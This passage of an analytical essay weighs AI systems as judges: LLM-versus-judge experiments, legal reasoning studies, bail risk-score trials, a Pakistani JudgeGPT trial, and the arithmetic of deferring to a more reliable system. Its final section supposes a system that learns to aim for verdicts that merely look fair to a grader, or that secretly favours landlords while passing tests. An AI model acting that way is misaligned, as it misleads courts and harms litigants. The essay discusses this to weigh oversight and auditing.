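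The 52 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. If half the judges sat in each state and 77 per cent followed the rule, only about 27 per cent could have followed the standard. A 50-point gap would be statistically significant with 61 judges, but Posner and Saran report no significant gap. The two papers probably classified some decisions differently.

Judges could score near 50 per cent by guessing, but also by behaving in other ways. Leaving sympathy aside, the case had four versions. The last two columns show how a judge would do by always applying the law of the place of the accident, or by always awarding full compensation.

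| Court | Accident happened in | Parties lived in | Correct result | Always the place of the accident | Always full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | State with a cap | State without | Cap | Right | Wrong |
| Wyoming (rule) | State without | State with a cap | No cap | Right | Right |
| South Dakota (standard) | State with a cap | State without | No cap | Wrong | Right |
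| South Dakota (standard) | State without | State with a cap | Cap | Wrong | Wrong |

Both of these judges would be right half the time, and so would a judge who tossed a coin. So we can't tell from the overall score whether the judges were careless, stuck to a habit or wanted injured people to get their money.

Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92, o4-mini 79 and Llama 4 Maverick 75, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both scored 50, according to Computertrends. Perfect obedience to the law is therefore recent, and not all language models achieve it.

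The design also limits what a perfect score means. The case turned on one technical question, which federal judges often leave to their clerks, and the judges faced no appeal or public criticism for a wrong answer. The original study had been public for years, so GPT-5's training data may have included it. Under a standard, the "correct" result is also partly a matter of interpretation. Posner and Saran followed the original study in counting departures from the law as errors, but they accept that judges who departed from it may have been using discretion that the standard allows.

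### Mistakes or equity

A Washington Post column about the war-crimes experiment, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the result shows either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom. Sud.ua's *GPT-5 здобув перемогу над суддями-людьми у юридичному протистоянні* reports that Posner and Saran see the judges' apparent weakness as a strength, because people can depart from a rule that would lead to a morally or socially bad result.

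The accident experiment gives this reading only limited support. In a summary of their study that Lutzi (2023) published, Klerman and Spamann say that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to apply the old place-of-accident rule instead. The standard invited these judges to consider the circumstances, so applying a mechanical rule looks like habit or error, and it is nearly the opposite of equity. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, another report on Posner's 2026 lecture, also mentions that the judges sometimes made factual or legal mistakes.

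Another result looks more like equity. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. That is easy to sympathise with, but a legislature that caps damages knows that some people will get less than they lost. If Aristotle's judge could ask these lawmakers about an ordinary accident between their own residents, they would tell her to apply the cap.

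They might answer differently about two visitors from Nebraska who collided in Kansas. If a cap is meant to keep insurance cheap for local people, applying it to the visitors does not serve that purpose. A judge could properly use this reason under South Dakota's standard, and could argue that it counts as equity under Wyoming's rule. The awards alone can't show whether the judges reasoned this way or just felt sorry for the plaintiff.

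### Telling a wise departure from a biased one

To distinguish these possibilities, we can ask whether the judge could give her real reason in public, whether she would apply it to similar cases, and whether her decision would stay the same if details that shouldn't matter were different.

The judge who accepts the hand-delivered letter does well on all of this. She can write in her judgment that the receipt proves what the registered letter was meant to prove. She would accept a hand-delivered letter from a landlord to a tenant, even if she disliked the landlord, and she would decide the same way if the tenant had a different accent. Judge Conti, who favours her friends, does badly, because the law she cites for a friend isn't her real reason and she won't apply it to a stranger.

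Someone may object that wise people often can't explain what they have noticed. An experienced firefighter may leave a building just before the floor collapses without knowing what alarmed him. It seems too strict to require a judge to explain her decision immediately, but somebody should be able to find the reason eventually. Courts have a stronger case than fire services for requiring an explanation, because a landlord who doesn't know why he lost can't show that the judge was mistaken.

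A more serious problem is that some terrible judges would pass these checks. Judge Albers could announce that property owners deserve to win, and then rule for every landlord, whatever the landlord's name or accent. He would fail only if we think owning property is irrelevant to who should win. The checks can expose a prejudice that a judge would want to hide, but not one that everybody around the judge shares, such as the racism of Charleston in 1800.

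### Applying the criteria to the sympathy result

In the war-crimes experiment, the defendants' characteristics seem to have influenced many of the judges, but the judges' written reasons never mentioned them. Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges instead discussed the precedent, which had no detectable effect on their decisions, and other legal and policy considerations.

The experiment tested whether changing irrelevant details would change judges' decisions, and for many judges it did. Because judges were assigned a defendant at random, the 45-point gap suggests that at least 45 in 100 would have decided differently if the other man had brought the appeal. Since each judge saw only one defendant, the experiment can't show which judges these were or whether a judge would have treated later defendants the same way.

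A defender of the judges could supply the missing reason, for instance that a decent man deserves more leniency than a hateful one. A judge could say this publicly and apply it to everyone, and it might justify a shorter sentence. But this appeal was about a question of law, and the answer shouldn't depend on which defendant raised it.

The sympathy effect therefore looks like bias, and in this respect GPT-4o did better than the judges. But this doesn't show that GPT-4o was a formalist, because an equitable judge would also have ignored the defendant's charm. The tribunal's lawmakers would hardly have wanted an exception for charming people. An experiment can only distinguish the two kinds of judge if it includes a case in which following the rule would defeat its purpose, and the researchers designed neither experiment to do that.

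A new experiment could vary the case of the tenant and the flood in two ways. The tenant either delivers the letter by hand and gets a receipt or forgets to give any notice, and she is either charming or rude. A formalist would rule for the landlord in all four versions. A judge swayed by sympathy would tend to favour the charming tenant, whether or not she had given notice. An equitable judge would rule for the tenant if she delivered the letter and against her if she forgot, whether she was charming or rude. Researchers could test a machine on hundreds of such cases at little cost.

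Current models might do well, since published judgments contain many arguments about the purpose of a statute. They might also depart from the law too readily, treating any hardship as a case the lawmaker did not foresee. A good experiment would therefore include several hardships that the lawmaker clearly foresaw, such as a tenant's difficulty in paying three months' rent.

Language models don't behave like formalists in every kind of case, and they differ from one another. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, gave models identical stories about efficient breach, which means breaking a contract because paying damages costs less than performing it. One model recommended breach 3.9 per cent of the time and another did so every time. When the contract fixed the damages in advance, models recommended breach 8.9 percentage points more often on average. Telling a model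 to act as an attorney made some model families more likely to recommend breach and others less likely.

Rizner and Krzus conclude that a court choosing a model is choosing between philosophies of contract. This seems right where the law leaves the decision open, and it limits the claim that machines just follow the law. Posner said in his lecture that if a case could go either way, he would want a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". People could argue about a court's choice of model too, but only if the court disclosed that it had made one.

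### Good reasons and right results

Researchers scored GPT-5 on whether it reached the right result. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such scores may be a poor measure of legal reasoning. In the study, GPT-5.4 assessed recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court approaches these cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

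The model received the Court's summary of the facts. In some runs it also received an expert's description of the four steps, and in others it worked out the steps from the Court's guide. Three senior law students compared its reasoning with the Court's and rated how fully it addressed each step.

GPT-5.4 nearly always included all four steps, even without instructions. Its reasoning was most complete with the expert's description, averaging 4.45 out of 5, compared with 3.95 without help. But the description didn't make its predictions more accurate. With it, GPT-5.4 agreed with the Court in 17 of the 22 cases that the students rated (77 per cent), compared with 18 (82 per cent) without help. A program that answered "violation" every time would also have scored 77 per cent.

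Across 60 rated answers, the completeness of the reasoning had almost no correlation with whether the prediction was right (*r* = 0.08). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with so few answers the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3. Most ratings were also 4 or 5, so they varied too little to reveal much of a relationship. The comparison with the program that always answers "violation" shows more clearly that a system can score respectably on accuracy without any legal reasoning, and that one that leans towards the usual outcome will tend to be wrong in unusual cases.

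In one unusual case, *Tergek v Türkiye*, a prison had withheld printouts and photocopies from a prisoner. The Court distinguished these from published books and accepted the restriction, because outsiders could hide messages in photocopies and prison staff could not reasonably be expected to check large numbers of them. GPT-5.4 missed this point. Raina and colleagues suggest that it lacked the Court's tacit knowledge of what makes a prison workable.

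The knowledge may have been tacit, but the Court wrote it down. The Court's reason also applies to any prisoner who receives bundles of photocopies. People hope for this kind of practical judgement from an experienced judge, and it meets the criteria that the sympathy effect failed. Some of GPT-5.4's other omissions are more excusable, since the model didn't have the parties' arguments.

The study also shows why a machine should get little credit just for stating a reason. GPT-5.4 could produce all four steps whether or not its prediction was right. *Generative Misinterpretation* argues more generally that people who favour using language models to interpret law take persuasive output as proof of a principled process. Yet their own experiments show that a system can produce persuasive legal prose without such a process.

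### Asking a model what the law means

Some judges want to use language models for a narrower purpose. Textualists hold that judges should give the words of a law their ordinary meaning, and Kevin Newsom, the judge in the trampoline case, proposed using models as one source of evidence about that meaning. Models learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing, so their answers might be less personal than a judge's intuition. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that this proposal rests on a misunderstanding of what judges are looking for.

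Pruss and Allen first object that the meaning of words depends on context, and somebody has to choose the context. A sign that reads "no vehicles in the park" may or may not ban a pushchair, depending on whether we consult a dictionary, think about what people do in parks, or ask what harm the sign was meant to prevent. A judge who questions a model makes the same choice when writing the prompt. Pruss and Allen accept that judges might be more consistent if courts agreed on one prompt and one model. But the engineers who built the model would then make some of the choices, and those choices would be harder to see.

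They also argue that ordinary meaning isn't a measurable fact. Textualists say they look for what a *reasonable* reader would understand, and deciding what is reasonable requires a value judgement. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tested a model against a survey of 2,800 people on whether things such as bicycles and ambulances are vehicles. They tried several prompts and settled on one that produced similar answers. Pruss and Allen object that this reconstructed a result the researchers already had. The objection is fair, but the method could still be useful if the same prompt also predicted the results of new surveys.

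Even a perfect survey may not settle a legal dispute. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination because of sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the ban protects gay and transgender employees, since an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men would not fire a woman for the same attraction. A dissenting judge replied that hardly anyone in 1964 would have understood the law that way. Both sides claimed to follow the law's ordinary meaning but disagreed about whether public opinion in 1964 was part of the context.

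The majority's approach also differs from Aristotle's. The majority held that the limits of the lawmakers' imagination were no reason to ignore what they had written, whereas Aristotle's equitable judge would ask what the lawmakers would have said about the case. In 1964 they might well have refused to protect gay employees, so equity doesn't always lead to the result that later generations find more just.

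Pruss and Allen argue persuasively that a model's answer doesn't measure legal meaning as a thermometer measures temperature, but the answer can still be useful. A judge might learn from a model that people use "landscaping" more broadly than she had realised, and then decide for herself whether that matters. The danger is that she will treat the model's answer as settling what the law should cover. In a later case, a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him, and Newsom asked three models what "physically restrained" means. Their answers consistently required tangible force. Most people may use the phrase that way, but a cashier held at gunpoint is no freer to leave than one whose hands are tied.

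Equity applies when a rule's ordinary meaning is clear but following it would be a mistake. Suppose a sign at a park gate bans vehicles. Most people and most language models would agree that an ambulance is a vehicle. But if someone has a heart attack in the park, the judge needs to know whether the people who put up the sign would have wanted the ambulance to stop at the gate.

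## When to follow a more reliable judge

A judge who asks a language model what "landscaping" covers still has to decide what to do with the answer, especially if it differs from her own. Doubts about a system's aims raise further problems, so suppose that it is aiming at the right answer and finds it more often than she does. She could ignore its answer, count it as one consideration among several, or defer to it, which means adopting its judgement because of where it came from rather than because she has seen the reasons for it.

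### Letting an authority replace one's own reasons

The case for full deference comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Raz discussed two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator weighs the reasons on both sides, and the decision then replaces those reasons. If the loser weighed them again and obeyed only when he reached the same result, there would have been no point in going to an arbitrator. Raz called a reason that replaces others in this way preemptive.

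In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski extended this idea from actions to beliefs. On her preemption view, the fact that an authority believes something should replace a person's own reasons on the matter, not just add to them. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she thinks a conscientious person lets the authority "stand in for" them in trying to get at the truth. She also allows that an object, or even a strategy, can be an authority, so a machine could presumably be one even if it has no beliefs.

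The main argument for the view is about track records:

1. The system is right more often than the judge on questions of this kind.
2. If she weighs her own reasons against its answer, she will sometimes depart from it.
3. Her departures will replace more right answers than wrong ones.
4. So she will be right most often if she always adopts its answer.

The third premise carries most of the weight, and some arithmetic shows when it is true.

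### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose the question is whether a landlord made reasonable efforts to find a new tenant. On such questions the judge is right 70 per cent of the time and the system 90 per cent. Suppose too that their errors are independent, meaning that she is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong. In 100 cases, the average result is:

| | System right | System wrong |
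|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 63 | 7 |
| Judge wrong | 27 | 3 |

The judge and the system disagree in 34 of the 100 cases, and the system is right in 27 of these, or about 79 per cent. If the judge knows nothing else about a disagreement, she should follow the system. Following it in only some disagreements, chosen at random, would make her less accurate. If she followed it in three out of four, she would be right in 85 cases out of 100, compared with 90 if she always followed it.

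In practice, the judge's and the system's errors are seldom independent, since the same forged letter may mislead both. This changes the 79 per cent figure but not the conclusion. At these levels of reliability, the system is always right in 20 more disagreements per 100 cases than the judge is, and it is right in at least 75 per cent of all disagreements.

Now suppose the landlord says he advertised the flat in the local newspaper in March, and the judge happens to know that the newspaper closed in January. In cases like this she is right 95 per cent of the time. If the system is still right 90 per cent of the time, they will disagree in 140 cases out of 1,000, and the system will be right in 45 of those, or about 32 per cent, so she should trust her own judgment. If the system has no record of the closure, it will probably be right less than 90 per cent of the time here, which gives her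 even more reason to overrule it.

If *h* is the judge's reliability and *s* is the system's, and their errors are independent, the system's share of the disagreements is

s(1 − h) / [s(1 − h) + h(1 − s)]

This is more than half exactly when *s* is greater than *h*. The judge should use the values of *s* and *h* for this case, given everything she knows about it. The track-record argument uses the average over all cases, so it fails for a judge who can tell when she is an exception.

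The argument for following a more reliable judge holds against someone who only thinks she can tell when her own judgement is better. Suppose she is 95 per cent reliable in one case out of ten and about 67 per cent reliable in the rest, for an average of 70. If she can identify those special cases and follows the more reliable judge in all the others, she will be right in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent if she always follows that judge. But if her feeling that a case is special means nothing, she will be only 70 per cent reliable in the cases she picks, and her overall accuracy will fall to 88 per cent, so she could lose four times as much as she could gain. To break even, about 82 per cent of the cases she picks must be ones in which she is 95 per cent reliable.

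She can gain more if she is more reliable than the system in some kinds of dispute. The system in the earlier example got 95 per cent of routine disputes right but only 45 per cent of unusual ones, while the judge got 82 and 72 per cent. If one dispute in five is unusual and she can always tell which, she can follow the system in the routine ones and decide the unusual ones herself. She will then be right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 85 for the system alone and 80 for the judge alone.

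### Keeping one's own reasons

Supporters of the total-evidence view think people should give an authority's judgement weight, often a great deal, but combine it with the reasons they already have. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Christoph Jäger objects to Zagzebski's "Hobbesian approach" and wants our own considerations to keep their proper role. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Jennifer Lackey rejects both always adding an authority's reasons to our own and always replacing ours with them.

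The table above supports keeping one's own reasons even when they don't change the verdict. When the judge and the system agree, they are right in 63 cases out of 66, or 95 per cent. When they disagree, the system is right 79 per cent of the time. A judge who had discarded her own view would be 90 per cent confident in both situations. The difference could matter, because a judge who is only 79 per cent sure may want to see another document before she evicts someone.

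Preemption also does worse when the answer is an amount. Suppose that neither the judge nor the system tends to award too much or too little, but that the system's awards vary around the right figure with a standard deviation of €200, and the judge's with one of €400. If their errors are independent, she does best by giving the system's figure four times the weight of her own. When the system proposes €2,000 and she would have said €3,000, she should award €2,200. This weighting reduces the standard deviation of her awards to about €179. Splitting the difference would make it about €224, which is worse than the €200 she would get by copying the system, because it gives her own figure too much weight.

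Another objection to preemption is that a judge who has set aside all her own reasons can't spot absurd answers. If the system calculates that a tenant owes €200,000 for five months in a €1,000-a-month flat, she has no basis for doubting it. A preemptionist can reply that such an answer shows the system isn't an authority on this occasion. That is reasonable, but the judge needs her own knowledge of rents to notice the mistake, so the preemptionist has to let her keep some of her reasons, at least for checking the authority.

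The best reply in defence of preemption is that the total-evidence view can count the same evidence twice. Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that an authority's belief usually gives a layperson reason to think that somebody has already evaluated her evidence better than she could. Suppose the judge found the landlord's letters evasive, but the system read the same letters and still ruled in his favour. If she now adds her impression of the letters to the system's answer, she counts them twice.

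This reply is convincing about the letters, but it doesn't apply to the newspaper, because the file has no record of its closing. Constantin and Grundmann defend only a limited version of preemption. So does Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, who thinks people can rationally disagree with an authority in a narrow range of cases. Few critics of preemption think laypeople should often overrule experts, so much of the practical disagreement is about which cases are exceptions.

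### Lange's four conditions

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) proposes a list of exceptions for AI systems. He thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is a machine. People who know that a system has an excellent record may assume it has already considered whatever they know. Human experts hesitate or contradict themselves when a question is beyond their expertise, while a system may give no such warning. A doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis has no other reasoning to replace it. The last two points apply less to current language models, which can express doubt and offer reasons, although those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

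On Lange's account, a user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, in four situations:

- *Domain mismatch:* the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- *Undermined reliability:* there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- *Conflicting authority:* a human expert or another AI system of similar reliability disagrees.
- *Novel evidence:* the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

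Unless one of the exceptions applies, the user should defer to the more reliable judge. Lange presents this as a total-evidence view, but in ordinary cases it is close to preemption, because the user's own reasons affect her verdict only if they reveal an exception. That seems about right for yes-or-no questions, but when the question is about an amount, deferring gives up the small gain from averaging her estimate with the judge's.

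A court could easily check for conflicting authority by asking a second model. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 disagreed in about one in five hard appeals, so judges would have had to think for themselves in at least that many. Domain mismatch is harder to recognise. The dispute Viktor settled looked like any other lease dispute, and he would have had no reason to think it fell outside a system's domain until he asked about the tenant's brother.

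The condition about novel evidence is the most important and the easiest to abuse, since anyone who dislikes an answer can usually think of something the system might have missed. Lange suggests telling the system about it and asking again. If the judge adds that the newspaper closed in January and the answer is still that the landlord's efforts were reasonable, she can ask what else he did. She might also add an irrelevant fact to see whether the answer changes, since a model that changed its answer in response to anything she added would be no use as a check.

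Lange accepts that few current AI systems qualify as authorities by his standard, though some medical imaging systems come close. He also thinks his account gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values, because somebody has to notice the exceptions. This is a good reason only if people notice real exceptions more often than they imagine false ones, and researchers have tested that on judges.

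### When judges overrule a risk score

Bail decisions suit such a test because the law in some US courts gives judges a single measurable aim. They are supposed to release most defendants while keeping pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

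For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also included facts the algorithm didn't use, such as a description of the charges and the defendant's address. The judges detained 12 per cent of the people the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining. Overall, they overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations.

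A strict judge may see little misconduct just because she releases few people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They also had to estimate how much misconduct detained defendants would have committed if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants, and some released nearly all of them. To make the estimate, they plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent.

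On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 per cent) higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. Around 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. About 10 per cent of the judges beat the algorithm, so a person and an algorithm together can do better than the algorithm alone.

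Better and worse judges had similar years of experience and overrode the algorithm about equally often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay. The others gave more weight to demographic facts such as race, and were more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

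The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, graphs judges' release rates after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Over the next few shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points, while the better judges' rate stayed roughly level. Hearing such a case taught a judge nothing about the next defendant, though it may well have made her feel that she understood the danger better than a formula did.

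The finding that one judge in ten beats the algorithm is hard to use, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, and a judge can't infer from long experience that she is one of them. If she knew only that nine colleagues in ten do worse than the algorithm, she would do best to follow it. The better judges might also have less of an advantage over a newer system. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing. This algorithm only added up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, but a current language model could read the whole report.

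### Trials of showing judges a score

Whether judges should obey a score is a separate question from whether seeing it improves their decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines the second question using interim data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random half of 1,891 cases. The PSA estimates risks from a defendant's age and criminal history, and leads to a recommendation about cash bail.

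The judge's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25 per cent when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation therefore had some influence, but it did not significantly change how often the judge made mistakes. A mistake here means releasing someone without bail who then misses court or commits a crime, or demanding bail from someone who would have done neither.

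The judge would not have done better by always following the PSA, either. The PSA recommended bail more often than the judge imposed it, and following it would have meant more unnecessary bail. Llama 3, a language model from 2024 that received the same facts, had the same fault. The researchers tried every weighting of the two kinds of mistake from 1:100 to 100:1, and none clearly favoured the PSA over the judge. The best rule they found for when to follow the PSA applied only to defendants with many risk factors and guaranteed an improvement of just 0.4 percentage points.

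These results seem to conflict with those from the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges would have done better to follow the algorithm. The two studies covered different places and scores, and they also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues used the algorithm to rank defendants but kept each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations, which depend on its cut-off as well as its ranking. A score can rank people well by risk, but its cut-off can still lead to bail recommendations for too many of them. In that case, a judge should defer to the ranking but choose the cut-off herself.

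In a later trial in Utah, the judges were harsher than the PSA. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score* on 9,855 cases that judges decided from papers alone. Judges demanded cash bail against the PSA's advice in 52.7 per cent of all cases when they didn't see it, and in 46.1 per cent when they did. Whether this was an improvement depends on how harmful one thinks bail is compared with crime. The more harmful one thinks bail is, the better the decisions with the PSA look.

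Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, while the judge needs to know whether bail would change that. Some people will stay out of trouble either way, and others will reoffend either way. Bail prevents no crime in either group, although the first has low scores and the second has high ones. Even with a perfectly accurate score, the judge would still have to work out whether bail would make a difference. If she treated a high score as an instruction to demand bail, she would be relying on the system outside its domain, which is the first of Lange's exceptions.

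Judges may also follow a score for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. The economist Alex Albright found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, perhaps because it partly shielded judges from blame if the defendant reoffended. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct by defendants. In the hearings described in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions.

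### A language model for working judges

Risk scores predict one thing, whereas a judge can ask a language model about almost anything. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an assistant called JudgeGPT with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half the national total. JudgeGPT used models from the GPT-4 family and searched a library of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. In the trial, 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it, 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 received only the general course.

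The specific training greatly increased judges' use of the tool. Judges who had it submitted about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those who had access but only the general course. Courts also seem to have closed more cases. In a district where about 20 per cent of the judges had received access and specific training, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent. This estimate is less certain than the one for prompts because it compares whole districts and covers only one year after the training began.

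The number of appeals per closed case did not rise. Mehmood and colleagues also had a language model compare judgments that the same judge wrote before and after the experiment began. The model rated the later judgment better 59 per cent of the time for judges with the tool and specific training, and 42 per cent for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's ratings about as often as they agreed with each other.

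But nobody measured whether the verdicts were correct. Litigants might not appeal a wrong verdict if the judgment is persuasive. Higher courts may overturn some of the Pakistani decisions, but that could take years.

The chat logs are more informative about deference. Nearly 60 per cent of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT to do much of the judging, such as working out the right decision or writing an order with little guidance. The logs don't show how often judges adopted what it wrote.

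Judges with the specific training asked fewer open-ended legal questions, where language models are more likely to invent things, and more often asked for help with summaries and wording. This is encouraging because it suggests that judges can learn which kinds of task to trust a system with, even if most are bad at deciding when to overrule it in individual cases.

Researchers could test whether judges overrule an AI system wisely by recording a judge's provisional answer, the system's answer and the judge's final answer in cases where the truth later comes out. A judge could keep the same record for herself. If she overruled the system 20 times and was right 15 times, that would be fairly good evidence of skill. If she and the system were equally likely to be right in those cases, she would be right at least 15 times only about 2 per cent of the time.

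### How a novice can recognise an expert

A judge can apply the arithmetic only if she knows roughly how reliable the system is. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can decide which of two supposed experts to trust when they disagree and she doesn't know enough to check what they say. She can consider their arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, whether other experts agree with them, and what people who assess experts think of them.

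Goldman thought that a novice who can't follow an argument may still notice which expert can answer the other's objections. This test works poorly for language models because they can argue fluently for either side, as Suttle and Lillis's advocates did. A litigant impressed by a system's defense of its verdict has learned that the system argues well, which is little evidence that the verdict is right.

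Agreement among experts counts for less than it seems if they aren't independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word, however many of them there are, because they would have agreed with him even if he were wrong. Language models learn from similar text and often make the same mistakes, though they don't copy each other so directly. A colleague who reached the same verdict before seeing the system's answer provides better support than a second model, even if the colleague is less reliable.

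Human experts earn degrees and licences by being assessed. The nearest equivalents for AI systems are benchmarks and independent audits. These can be more thorough than any examination for a human judge, since a tester can give a system thousands of cases. But a high score may reflect only how consistent a system is, or how much people like its prose. A novice therefore has to know which tests to trust, which is much like the problem of knowing which judge to trust.

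Lange observes that AI systems work without the social and economic pressures that can distort a human expert's judgement. A human expert might hope for more work from the landlord, for example. But the company that sells an AI system might hope for the same if landlords bring most of the cases and choose where to bring them. Litigants therefore have reason to ask who pays for the system and who tested it.

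Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can't check the calculations behind a predicted eclipse, but she can see whether it happens. Similarly, a judge who knows no statistics can check whether the people a system rated as low risk came back to court. She can't check a judgment about whether a landlord's efforts were reasonable this way, because no later event will settle the question. At best, she can test the system on the factual questions in the dispute, such as whether the flat was advertised.

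Track records also go out of date. A human expert with a good twenty-year record is still much the same person, but a company may replace its model several times a year, and the old model's record is only indirect evidence about the new one. Courts can test each new version on the same set of old cases before they use it, which they could not do with a new judge. They would need to keep those cases private, because a model that had seen the answers in training would score well without being any more reliable.

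## Deferring to a system whose values are uncertain

The arithmetic for following a more reliable judge depends on the system trying to find the right answer, and an adviser may have other aims. Whitcomb's evil sage knows what his visitors ought to do, and the more he knows, the better he can mislead them. A machine judge could have bad aims without anybody intending it. Developers train systems partly on people's approval, so a system may learn to aim for verdicts that look fair to a grader, which are usually but not always fair.

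Value uncertainty means not knowing whether a system aims at what is right or only appears to. Here, a system's values are *sound* if it is trying to reach the right verdict and *unsound* if it is trying to do something else.

### How much doubt a judge can tolerate

Suppose a judge is right in 70 per cent of disputes about whether a tenant owes money, while an AI system is right in 95 per cent if its values are sound and 20 per cent if they are not. A system with unsound values would still sometimes be right because, for example, one that favoured landlords would give the correct verdict whenever the landlord deserved to win.

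If *u* is the chance that the system's values are unsound, a judge who always follows it will be right with probability

0.95 × (1 − *u*) + 0.20 × *u* = 0.95 − 0.75*u*

This is more than 0.70 only if *u* is below one third. If *u* is 10 per cent, following the system will make her right 87.5 per cent of the time. If *u* is 50 per cent, following it will make her right only 57.5 per cent of the time, so she should decide alone.

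The more accurate a judge is, the less doubt about a system's values she should tolerate before deferring to it. A judge who is right 90 per cent of the time should defer only if the chance that the system is unsound is below about 7 per cent, because a sound system would improve her verdicts only a little and an unsound one would make them much worse. For a rushed court that is right 60 per cent of the time, the limit is about 47 per cent.

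A one-in-three chance of bad aims is the right limit only if all mistakes are equally bad. An honest judge's mistakes go in various directions and many are small, but an unsound system's mistakes would serve its aims and might be the ones that hurt people most, such as evicting tenants whom landlords want to replace. If they are three times as bad as the mistakes of the judge or a sound system, the expected harm from following the system is 0.05 × (1 − *u*) + 3 × 0.80 × *u*, compared with 0.30 if the judge decides alone, and the limit falls to about 11 per cent. If they are ten times as bad, it falls to about 3 per cent.

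Irreversible decisions also require more caution. If a court discovers that the system favours landlords, it can order a refund for a tenant who wrongly had to pay €2,000, but it can't easily give her back a flat where somebody else now lives. Suppose an audit will show for certain whether the system's values are sound, and delaying an eviction until then does one twentieth as much harm as a wrong verdict. A judge who follows an unsound system makes 50 more mistakes per 100 cases than she would alone (80 instead of 30). Waiting is therefore worthwhile if 0.50 × *u* is more than 0.05, where *u* is the probability that the system's values are unsound, so the judge should follow the system immediately only if *u* is below 10 per cent. With the payment order, she can follow the system now and correct the result later. Real audits are less conclusive than this one, which makes waiting less valuable.

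A widely used system with bad aims can do more harm than a judge with bad aims because it affects every court at once. In 1,000 disputes involving tenants, judges deciding alone would make about 300 mistakes, a sound system 50 and an unsound one 800. On these figures, deferring to the system reduces the expected number of mistakes only if the chance that it is unsound is below one-third. Repetition alone doesn't change that limit, because it multiplies all the figures equally. But the limit falls if 800 mistakes are more than 800 times as bad as one, and they probably are. Appeal courts can cope with scattered errors but would struggle if most verdicts were wrong, and the tenants would have no better court to go to. If the harm rises with the square of the number of mistakes, for example, the limit is about 14 per cent.

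### Why a good record may not settle the matter

The natural response is to test the system on disputes whose answers are known. If an unsound system were right only 20 per cent of the time on every kind of dispute, ten tests would be enough to detect it. It would pass all ten about once in ten million attempts, while a sound system would pass them all about 60 per cent of the time.

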